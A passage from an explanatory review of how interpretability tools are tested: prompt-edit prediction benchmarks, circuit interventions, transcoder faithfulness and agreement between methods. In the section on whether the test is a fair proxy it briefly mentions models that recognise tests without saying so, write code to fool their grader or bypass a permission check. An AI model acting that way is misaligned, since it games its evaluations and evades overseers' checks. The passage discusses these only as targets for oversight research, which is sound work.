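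In both cases, and in general, the tool made the predictor more inclined to think that the edit would not matter. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. A reader of the forum version of the paper, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, asked whether the tools suffered more from suggesting wrong causes or from missing the right ones. The shift towards "no effect" suggests that missed causes were the larger problem, at least for this tool. When the tool's output doesn't mention a link, the predictor seems to treat that as evidence that there is none. Correcting for this tendency would not be enough to produce uplift, because AUROC depends only on how the claims are ranked, and a uniform shift in the probabilities does not change the ranking.

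### The missing control

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it changes both the task and the kind of behaviour. Auditors in the earlier tests had to name a planted behaviour, whereas predictors in CHIVE have to forecast how a prompt edit will change a natural one.

| | Name the behaviour | Predict the effect of a prompt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | The tools helped | The missing control |
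| Natural behaviour | No answer key | No uplift |

The tools may have failed because the behaviours were natural, or because they predict this kind of change poorly on any model. In the second case, the result is weak evidence about transfer, because the tools would have failed on planted behaviours too.

How strongly a lack of uplift in CHIVE counts against transfer depends on whether the tools help with the same task on planted behaviours. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of seeing no uplift is 95% if transfer fails. If the tools were known to help on planted behaviours, the chance of no uplift under transfer might be 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.11, and the odds of transfer would fall about ninefold. If the tools were known to fail on planted behaviours, the chance would be 95% whether or not transfer holds, and the odds would not change.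 Someone who considers both possibilities equally likely should use the average chance under transfer, (0.1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.525, which gives a ratio of about 0.55, so the odds fall by a little less than half.

The control looks feasible. Researchers could take a model with the planted submarine habit, collect prompts where the habit appears, and run CHIVE's experiments on them. One edit might replace a naval topic with farming, and another might change only the country. The same predictors would judge the same kind of claims with the same tools. The planted claims should be about as hard as the natural ones for a predictor that has only the transcript, since otherwise a difference in uplift might reflect a difference in difficulty.

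Zhong and colleagues' Pando experiment comes closest to this control, because its rules were planted and its predictors had to forecast decisions on new cases. Sparse autoencoder features gave practically no help even there, so the task itself may explain much of CHIVE's result for that tool. Pando provides no similar evidence about activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders.

CHIVE did not test relevance patching or gradient attribution, the methods that helped in Pando. Karvonen and colleagues allowed predictors only to read activations. This restriction was reasonable because the correct answer to each claim is the result of an intervention. A predictor that could edit the prompt would just run the experiment, and one that could steer the model or patch its activations could come close to running it. Gradient attribution is a borderline case, since it estimates the effect of a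 change without making it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal links might be recoverable only from a model's weights or circuits, so their result does not count against circuit methods.

It is also unclear how much the tools could have improved the predictions. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, in which case even a perfect tool would fall well short of an AUROC of 1. The models' own explanations did not help either, for any of five predictors ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues had somewhat more success by training Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about the models themselves. The trained models only matched Opus reading the transcript on the filtered claims, but beat it by 0.015 and 0.033 on the unfiltered ones. So it is possible to improve somewhat on the transcript-only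 baseline, mostly on the vaguer claims that the filters remove. To estimate how much improvement is possible on the filtered claims, researchers could give the predictor CHIVE's verified explanation and test it on edits that the explanation does not mention. If even that explanation barely helped, the tools' failure would be weaker evidence against them.

### Whether the test is a fair proxy

Running a prompt edit is easy, so nobody needs a tool to predict its effect. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for harder cases, where interpretability tools matter most because nothing else can check their answers. For example, in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, Anthropic has used these tools to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. If a tool cannot explain odd behaviour when the cause is simple and checkable, Karvonen and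 colleagues take that as a bad sign for the harder cases.

In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues also describe how the proxy may mislead. Most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas system cards discuss behaviour such as a model writing code to fool its grader. A model may represent such sophisticated behaviour more clearly, which would make it easier for a tool to read. System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour, though the first kind of claim often implies the second. For example, saying that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the check alone. Until tools do better on the proxy, Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive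 evidence".

Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, commented on the forum version that he considered the test fair, had thought the tools might plausibly help, and lowered his opinion of them when they did not. Some causes of behaviour changes are far from obvious. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last, although its written reasoning gave the show's fame as the reason. A tool might have revealed that the model was paying unusual attention to list position.

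But Marks never expected the tools to do best at predicting the effects of prompt edits. He has more hope for questions that are hard to settle by changing the input. For example, testing whether a model held back from serious harm only because it suspected a test would require a convincing scenario in which it could, say, kill someone, and such scenarios are very difficult to build. CHIVE includes only behaviours whose causes an investigator found by editing prompts, which favours a predictor that works from the prompt. Marks has a fair point about where the tools might be useful, but it is not yet evidence that they are, because the cases he has in mind have no known answers to check the tools against.

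A follow-up, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), shows that reading activations can help predict some natural behaviour. It used 489 multiple-choice questions about how Qwen3.6-27B would respond to an unedited prompt, such as how its reply would begin. An activation oracle answered 71% correctly, against 48% for GLM-5.3, a larger model that saw only the prompt. However, the oracle had been trained partly to predict behaviour, and the questions did not test whether it could predict what would change the model's response. On five oversight tasks, including judging whether an answer would have been different if the user had not volunteered an opinion, the oracle did slightly worse than GLM-5.3, with an average AUROC of 0.796 against 0.828. The oracle worked alone in these comparisons, so they do not show whether it would help a predictor that already has the transcript.

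The follow-up disagrees with CHIVE about whether a model has better access to its own behaviour than an outsider with the same training data. Karvonen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen did when both were trained on the same claims about Qwen. They got the same result with the models' roles reversed. In the follow-up, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, Qwen3.6-27B reached an average AUROC of 0.907 on the oversight tasks after training on questions about itself, while two larger outside models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647. If Karvonen and colleagues are right about prompt edits, the activations may hold little that a good reader of transcripts could not work out, and better tools would not help much. But if the advantage in the follow-up extends to prompt edits, present tools are missing information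 that the model can use. Neither study tested planted behaviours. They used different models, data and questions, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

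## Predicting the effects of interventions inside natural models

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing a model's activations instead of its prompt. For example, if certain attention heads supply the model's answer, removing them should stop the model from giving that answer, replacing their activations with those from another prompt should produce the other prompt's answer, and amplifying them should make the model more confident. Researchers write down these predictions, run the interventions, and compare the predictions with the measured effects. Because the measured effects show whether the predictions were right, this test also works on natural mechanisms.

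Researchers have to make their prediction before running the intervention, and the result has to be able to prove it wrong. They usually find a circuit by intervening on a model's components and keeping those that affect the behavior they are studying. If they then show that the circuit still works when they overwrite everything else, they have largely repeated the test they used to choose it.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives an unusually clear example. McCann required in advance a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of ablating each component. On small transformers trained to track brackets, predictions from integrated gradients reached 0.9995. However, this method adds up the slope of the output along the whole path from a component's average activation to its actual one, and

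```
sum of slopes along the path = output at the actual value − output at the average value
```

The right-hand side is the effect of replacing the activation with its average, so the "prediction" is just another way of computing the measurement. McCann acknowledges this and treats the result as a check on the arithmetic. He then uses predictions from one network for other networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. These predictions could fail, and did, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69.

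Plain gradient attribution, which uses the slope at a single point, does make a real forecast, but it did badly in McCann's tests. Correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 on five small networks, and the correlation was 0.05 on Pythia-70m, where the test covered only six layers and a little text. McCann attributes the poor results to training flattening the slope of the loss. This flattening may matter less when researchers trace the score of a particular answer.

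### Forecasts from the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a natural model, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away, the model has to finish with "Mary". According to the paper, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

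When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of the gap between its scores for the two names. This is weak evidence for the account, because they had selected the circuit's heads through interventions on the same kind of sentence. A smaller circuit that left out two of the seven groups of heads did about as well.

Other experiments tested the account more strictly. If the name movers supply the answer, removing them all should destroy it, but the gap shrank by only 5%. Wang and colleagues, who had not expected this, found "backup" heads that take over when the name movers are removed, and added eight of them to the circuit.

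Wang and colleagues then tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should lose about the same amount. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would produce the largest difference, they found a difference of 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56.

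A more specific claim by Wang and colleagues held up better. They suspected that the heads that detect the repetition pass on the *position* of the first "John", not the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with altered position information, the gap fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the attention-steering heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

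Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict which prompts would make GPT-2 fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives away the milk. GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

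Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The experiment had no baseline without the tool, and a person who thought about the task might well have guessed that a second "Mary" would cause errors. The forecast was right about the output, but the mechanism behind the errors remained partly unexplained, because the attention-steering heads also attended to the added "Mary", a behavior the original analysis did not cover.

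### Circuit tracing and its perturbation checks

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to obtain such forecasts for many prompts, using the attribution graphs with which Anthropic studies its models. The method first trains a *cross-layer transcoder*, a dictionary of features that resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a test set that excluded tokens that were very easy to predict.

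The uncorrected replacement is too inaccurate for studying a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise activations at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt. It would do so whether or not its features worked like the original MLP layers, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism.

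With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

```
strength of arrow from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t
```

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Because a full graph can have millions of arrows, the researchers keep only the features and arrows that contribute most to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

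Each arrow is a prediction about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the sign of a feature group's activations, write the result into the original model, and measure the later features and the output. For example, the graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from "Michael Jordan" and one from "sport". Suppressing the feature group on either path should therefore make "basketball" less likely but have little effect on the other group, and this is roughly what happened.

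The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into these numbers. The graph correctly predicted which path would be disrupted, but it did not reliably predict the exact answer.

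They report that the measured effects were generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively across prompts, with some deviations. However, their procedure made agreement somewhat more likely. In the main demonstration, they intervened over whichever range of layers reduced the answer's score most. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so effects that run through changes in attention could not contradict a graph's predictions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

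Some of the forecasts are also easy to guess from the feature labels. Someone told that a group of features stands for "ends in 6" might expect removing it to change the last digit. Researchers could test what the arrows contribute by comparing forecasters who see the whole graph with forecasters who see only the labels.

### A replacement that computes something else

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs on the training data by a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, shows this with a network that returns the absolute value of each number it receives. It uses two neurons per number:

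```
|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),   where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise
```

A transcoder trained to imitate this network normally learns the same two features for each number. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, in the training data. When this input made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a single feature that recognises the whole input and produces the whole answer, although the original network does not treat that input specially. Training that rewards sparsity favours this feature because it replaces three others.

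A simplified example with invented numbers shows why some interventions would not reveal the problem. Suppose the memorising feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and no other feature is active.

| First three inputs | Original network | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

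The two agree on the original input and when an experimenter sets all three numbers to zero. They differ when the experimenter halves only the first number, because the feature wrongly implies that the second and third outputs will fall too. A test that only removes things completely would have missed this error.

To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the original layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the layer's inputs. In the toy network, this removed the memorising feature. He expects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real models because of superposition, and he asks readers to hold all the note's claims with low confidence. The example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it affects graphs of real models.

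### Heads whose supposed role did not carry over

Even several successful interventions on the original model may not establish what a component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that involved arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

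In one case that looked promising, removing five attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B badly damaged its answers to questions about adding and subtracting times, and did much less damage on other tasks. A simple classifier could read information about the task from these heads' activations. Restoring the most important head's normal activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude that the model uses this head's output to determine which operation to perform.

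If the head carried an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. When Quirke tried this, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. As a control, he moved in activations from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the corresponding rise was 1.338. Without this control, the first result would have looked like a success, but the head apparently carried general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

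Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that passed the three weaker tests (removal, readability and repair), but none passed the transfer test. He ran the transfer test on only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and it may not be sensitive enough. In Qwen, transferring a known task signal raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In a tiny purpose-built model, a similar intervention did override an explicit instruction, but in only one of three training runs. The heads may therefore carry an instruction that this kind of swap fails to transfer. Even so, passing the three weaker tests is not enough to show that a head "selects addition".

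### How the score depends on the intervention

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also recomputed the 87% score of the indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways. Overwriting connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. In one version the median was well over 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, and so did intervening at every token position.

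The average also hides large differences between prompts. Some individual scores were tens of thousands of per cent, and a circuit can get a good average partly because very high and very low scores cancel out. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the worst cases.

Compiled networks have the same problem. In the letter-counting network from Tracr, the second attention layer has a direct connection to the input but uses it only to get each token's position. It gets the information about which tokens are x from the first MLP layer. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in the input from another prompt along the direct connection changes nothing the layer uses, and the connection appears unnecessary. Setting the input to zero destroys the positions, so the connection then appears essential. Three circuit-finding methods had seemed imperfect when scored against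 the circuit that zeroing implies, but once adapted to work on connections, all three perfectly recovered the circuit that swapping implies.

Like InterpBench's answer key, a tool's calibration score therefore holds only for a particular kind of intervention. But someone who really understood a mechanism should be able to predict how the results will differ between zeroing, averaging and swapping. These differences make good forecasting questions, even though they are a nuisance for anyone who wants a single score.

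### Confidence when researchers choose tests as they go

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state exactly which average they are estimating. They have to specify a population of inputs, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over both populations. For activation patching, the score is

```
recovery = (patched gap − altered gap) / (original gap − altered gap), limited to 0–1
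```

where each gap is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, and the patched run is the altered prompt with some activations from the original one.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand and looks once. In practice, people check the results as they arrive and stop when they look convincing, which makes misleading results more likely. Asiaee instead uses *confidence sequences*, which give an interval after each test. There is a 95% probability that *all* of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point.

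Researchers also like to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to break their explanation. This finds failures faster but distorts the average. Suppose 10% of the interventions in the population recover only half the gap, and the rest recover all of it. The true average is 0.95. A researcher who spends half the tests on the difficult 10% will see an average of 0.75. The remedy is to weight each result by how common its type is in the population divided by how often the researcher sampled it:

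```
difficult: 0.1/0.5 = 0.2        easy: 0.9/0.5 = 1.8
0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5  +  0.5 × 1.8 × 1  =  0.95
```

Researchers can use all earlier results to decide where to look for failures, as long as they set the sampling probabilities before each test and give every intervention in the population a nonzero chance of being selected.

Asiaee applied confidence sequences to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the gap on average, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 under a simpler, more cautious formula. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% and reached the same certificate after 110 tests. Certified high recovery is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two circuits. Capping the score at 1 also hides cases where a circuit recovers more than the full gap.

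The certificate also depends heavily on the chosen interventions. One simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says that his method deals with estimating an average accurately and leaves open whether the proposed explanation captures the real causal structure.

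### A sealed test that would bear on transfer

None of these studies tests transfer directly. That would require taking a tool with a known score on planted mechanisms and checking whether it predicts the effects of interventions equally well in naturally trained models. Such a test could work as follows.

1. *Calibrate the forecasts.* Forecasters use the tool on planted mechanisms and predict the results of interventions. Equally skilled forecasters do the same without the tool, which gives the uplift on planted cases.
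2. *Draw natural behaviours at random* from a list compiled before anyone applies the tool. The list should leave out published mechanisms. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main parts of the indirect-object circuit, apparently from memory, since it credits the work to the wrong laboratory. A language model used as a forecaster could score well on such a case without the tool.
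3. *Explore, then freeze the account.* The tool's users may run, say, single-component ablations on one set of prompts. They then write down their account and can no longer change it.
4. *Seal the forecasts.* Somebody else draws new interventions on new prompts, including types that nobody used during exploration, such as removing several components together, halving an activation or swapping it between tasks. Each forecaster records the expected direction and size of every effect before anyone runs the experiments.
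5. *Compare with the no-tool forecasters*, who receive the same prompts and the same exploratory measurements, but not the tool's output.

New prompts matter because an effect can be confined to the kind of text in which researchers found it. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers identified in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The exploratory measurements matter because a forecaster can often do well by assuming that a component will have the same effect as last time. Most single interventions in a large network probably change very little, so the test should also include enough large effects that a forecaster cannot do well by always predicting no change.

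A simple measure of uplift is the share of the no-tool forecasters' error that the tool removes:

```
uplift = 1 − (mean squared error with the tool / mean squared error without it)
```

Suppose the errors on planted mechanisms are 0.08 without the tool and 0.02 with it, an uplift of 0.75. If the errors on natural mechanisms are 0.08 and 0.06, the uplift is 0.25. The tool would still be useful on natural mechanisms, but less than its score on planted mechanisms suggested. The planted and natural tests should use the same forecasters and the same types of intervention, since otherwise harder questions could explain a drop in uplift. Both tests should also cover many behaviours, because forecasts about a single behaviour are not independent.

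If the uplift on natural mechanisms matched the uplift on planted ones, this would be good evidence that the tool's forecasts are equally useful on both, for behaviours, prompts and interventions like those in the test. This *predictive adequacy* may be all that someone needs to choose which components to edit. A match would not identify the mechanism uniquely, because any other account that implies the same results would also have passed. For example, an account of the indirect-object circuit that omits the backup heads could pass any number of tests that leave the name movers in place, but would fail one that removed them all.

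## Agreement between independent methods

An account of a mechanism can pass every test of one kind and still contain an error that such tests cannot detect. For this reason, researchers in other sciences often examine the same thing with a second method that has different weaknesses. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result *robust* if several independent methods lead to it. Ian Hacking gave a well-known example in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). The small dense bodies that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets might have been artefacts of the microscope, but a fluorescence microscope, which relies on different physics, shows them in the same places. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false picture. This reasoning is known as the *argument from coincidence*.

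Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher of science, objected that different methods often give conflicting results, and that the argument provides no way to weigh them against each other. It is also hard to say when two methods are independent, and both problems arise in interpretability.

### What an agreement is worth

Suppose two tools answer yes-or-no questions about a model, such as whether it uses a certain attention head to choose a name, and each tool is right a share p of the time. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then

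```
both right = p² + r × p(1 − p)
both wrong = (1 − p)² + r × p(1 − p)
confidence after agreement = both right / (both right + both wrong)
```

For two tools that are each right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Tools agree | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 9% | 58% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 79% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

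If two tools make all the same errors, the second adds no evidence. The table also shows that, for tools of a given accuracy, an agreement is weaker evidence the more often the tools agree, because the extra agreement comes from shared errors.

These figures cover all the questions on which the tools agree, but confidence in a particular "yes" also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. If only one claim in ten is true and each tool is right 70% of the time on both true and false claims, two independent "yes" answers raise the probability from 10% to 38%. Agreement is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because two tools that are both wrong will often give different wrong answers. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two independent tools with 70% accuracy are right 98% of the time when they agree.

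Interpretability methods have much more in common with each other than Hacking's two microscopes do. Most circuit-finding methods use the same activations from the same pairs of prompts, and researchers judge the resulting circuits by overwriting activations, which is often how they found them. Sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders are both trained to reconstruct activations. A person or a language model usually then decides whether the output makes sense, and a plausible mistake may persuade them whichever tool produced it.

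### Two accounts of the same small network

One dispute shows that disagreement can be hard to interpret even for a very small network. The network's task is to combine two reorderings of five items, a and b, by doing one after the other. The result is always one of the 120 possible reorderings, which form what mathematicians call a *group*, with the combining operation called multiplication. The network passes a and b through a single hidden layer and scores all 120 possible answers. Nobody specified how it should solve this artificial task, so its mechanism is natural.

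Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix (a square grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. A set of matrices that combine in the same way as the group's elements is called a *representation*. Each possible answer c then gets the score

```
score of c = trace( M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹ )
```

where M(a) is the matrix for a, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The right answer always gets the highest score.

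They offered four kinds of evidence. The formula for two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. The hidden layer appeared to contain the matrix products. Removing the parts that should be essential under this account destroyed performance, while removing the rest did no harm and sometimes helped.

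Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that a typical neuron responds to *cosets*, which are sets of reorderings with something in common, such as moving the item in place 5 to place 1. For example, one neuron can check whether the combined reordering does this by adding two numbers:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
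|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the first reordering, if it moves the item from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from the second reordering, if it moves the item from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel if and only if the combined reordering moves the item from place 5 to place 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending places, are enough to identify any reordering of five items.

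Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. The output scores are one example. In the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues identified, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of items the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. So the score of c is the number of items that c and the correct answer send to the same place, minus 1. A network that counts shared cosets, as described above, would produce the same scores up to a constant without multiplying matrices.

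Stander and colleagues then tested their account by intervening on 128 trained networks. As expected if neurons work by cancellation, accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. Their account also led to a more surprising prediction. The hidden layer sets negative sums to zero and so loses half the cases in which the numbers fail to cancel. Replacing this step with the absolute value keeps those cases and, as predicted, reduced the networks' error.

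### What settled the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed the structure that explains how the neurons work together, a small set of points that the matrices only swap with one another. For reorderings of five items, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, one for each item. A neuron that tracks such a point responds to cosets, because many reorderings send the point to the same place. It also belongs to a single representation, because that representation's matrices move the points.

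To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove how accurate a network must be. Their program works in four steps:

1. It uses the account to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network can differ from the idealised one.
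4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

If the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the correct answer. If the real network could reduce the lead by as much as 8, the program guarantees nothing for that input. A false account can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it wrong.

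Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to essentially perfect accuracy. The program based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. The representation account could not support a guarantee either, because it did not specify how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Using their own account, Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 inputs, but they got no useful guarantee for roughly half. They could often see why their account failed. In some networks, for example, certain pairs of points had no corresponding neuron.

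The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

The interventions by Stander and colleagues were much weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where that account could not be true, the results still appeared to support it. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that someone turned a partly correct account into a program that was too conservative.

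This kind of proof depends on a finite list of inputs and an exact definition of the right answer, and most language tasks have neither. Even for groups, *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the question of which representations a network will learn as unsolved, since these vary between training runs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically how training leads to such representations.

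Stegenga's objection applies here, because no rule for weighing the first two accounts would have given the right answer. Researchers made progress by finding a third account that explained each team's results.

### Agreement between circuits in language models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured agreement between two methods, relevance patching and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, in five ordinary language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used both methods to score every part of each model on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, with 1,000 examples per task. The methods are far from independent, because both belong to the gradient-attribution family and differ only in how they estimate a component's influence on the output.

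The circuit for an example was the top-scoring 10% of parts, and the circuit for a task was every part that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

Although the two methods have much in common, their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 when the circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP layers. This is more than chance, since two random selections of a tenth of these parts would overlap by about 0.05. But the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

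They also checked whether circuits are consistent across examples and specific to their task. The table shows the results for integrated gradients, with relevance patching in brackets. Reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is.

| Parts | Reuse | Specificity gap |
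|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% (78.4%) | 0.7 points (5.4) |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% (4.5%) | 29.4 points (26.8) |

Circuits made of heads and layers did well on two tests. The same parts kept reappearing, and on most tasks removing them did more damage than removing a random set of the same size. However, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP layers that probably do general work for any task. Such parts would pass both tests whether or not they had anything to do with the task in question, so the two tests can agree even when the explanation is wrong.

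The same problem could affect the overlap of 0.23, because the two methods may agree mainly on general-purpose layers. Comparing one method's addition circuit with the other method's circuit for science questions would test this. If those circuits overlap as much as the two addition circuits do, the methods' agreement is not specific to addition.

Measured agreement can also depend on details unrelated to the network. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short, artificial logic proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to have 75% of its weights at zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, and the two lists had an average overlap of 0.666.

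Many heads had equal scores, however, and the program broke ties in numerical order. If every head had the same score, this rule would put heads 1 to 10 on both lists and produce perfect agreement. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A comparison based on groups of connections gave 0.163, but random groups chosen with the same scores gave 0.155. Two circuits extracted from the same network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size at 75% sparsity.

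Some broader claims were more robust. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and for each type of circuit the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. The low overlap in the main comparison may also be correct, because the two networks were trained separately and may have learned different mechanisms. These results show that an overlap score is uninformative without a random baseline, but they don't show that the extraction method is wrong.

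### Many explanations can pass the same tests

The argument from coincidence works best if there is one right answer for the methods to reach. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They used a network small enough that they could try every possibility. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true.

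Researchers searched a network for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation such as AND or OR, requiring that its activations always match the operation. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

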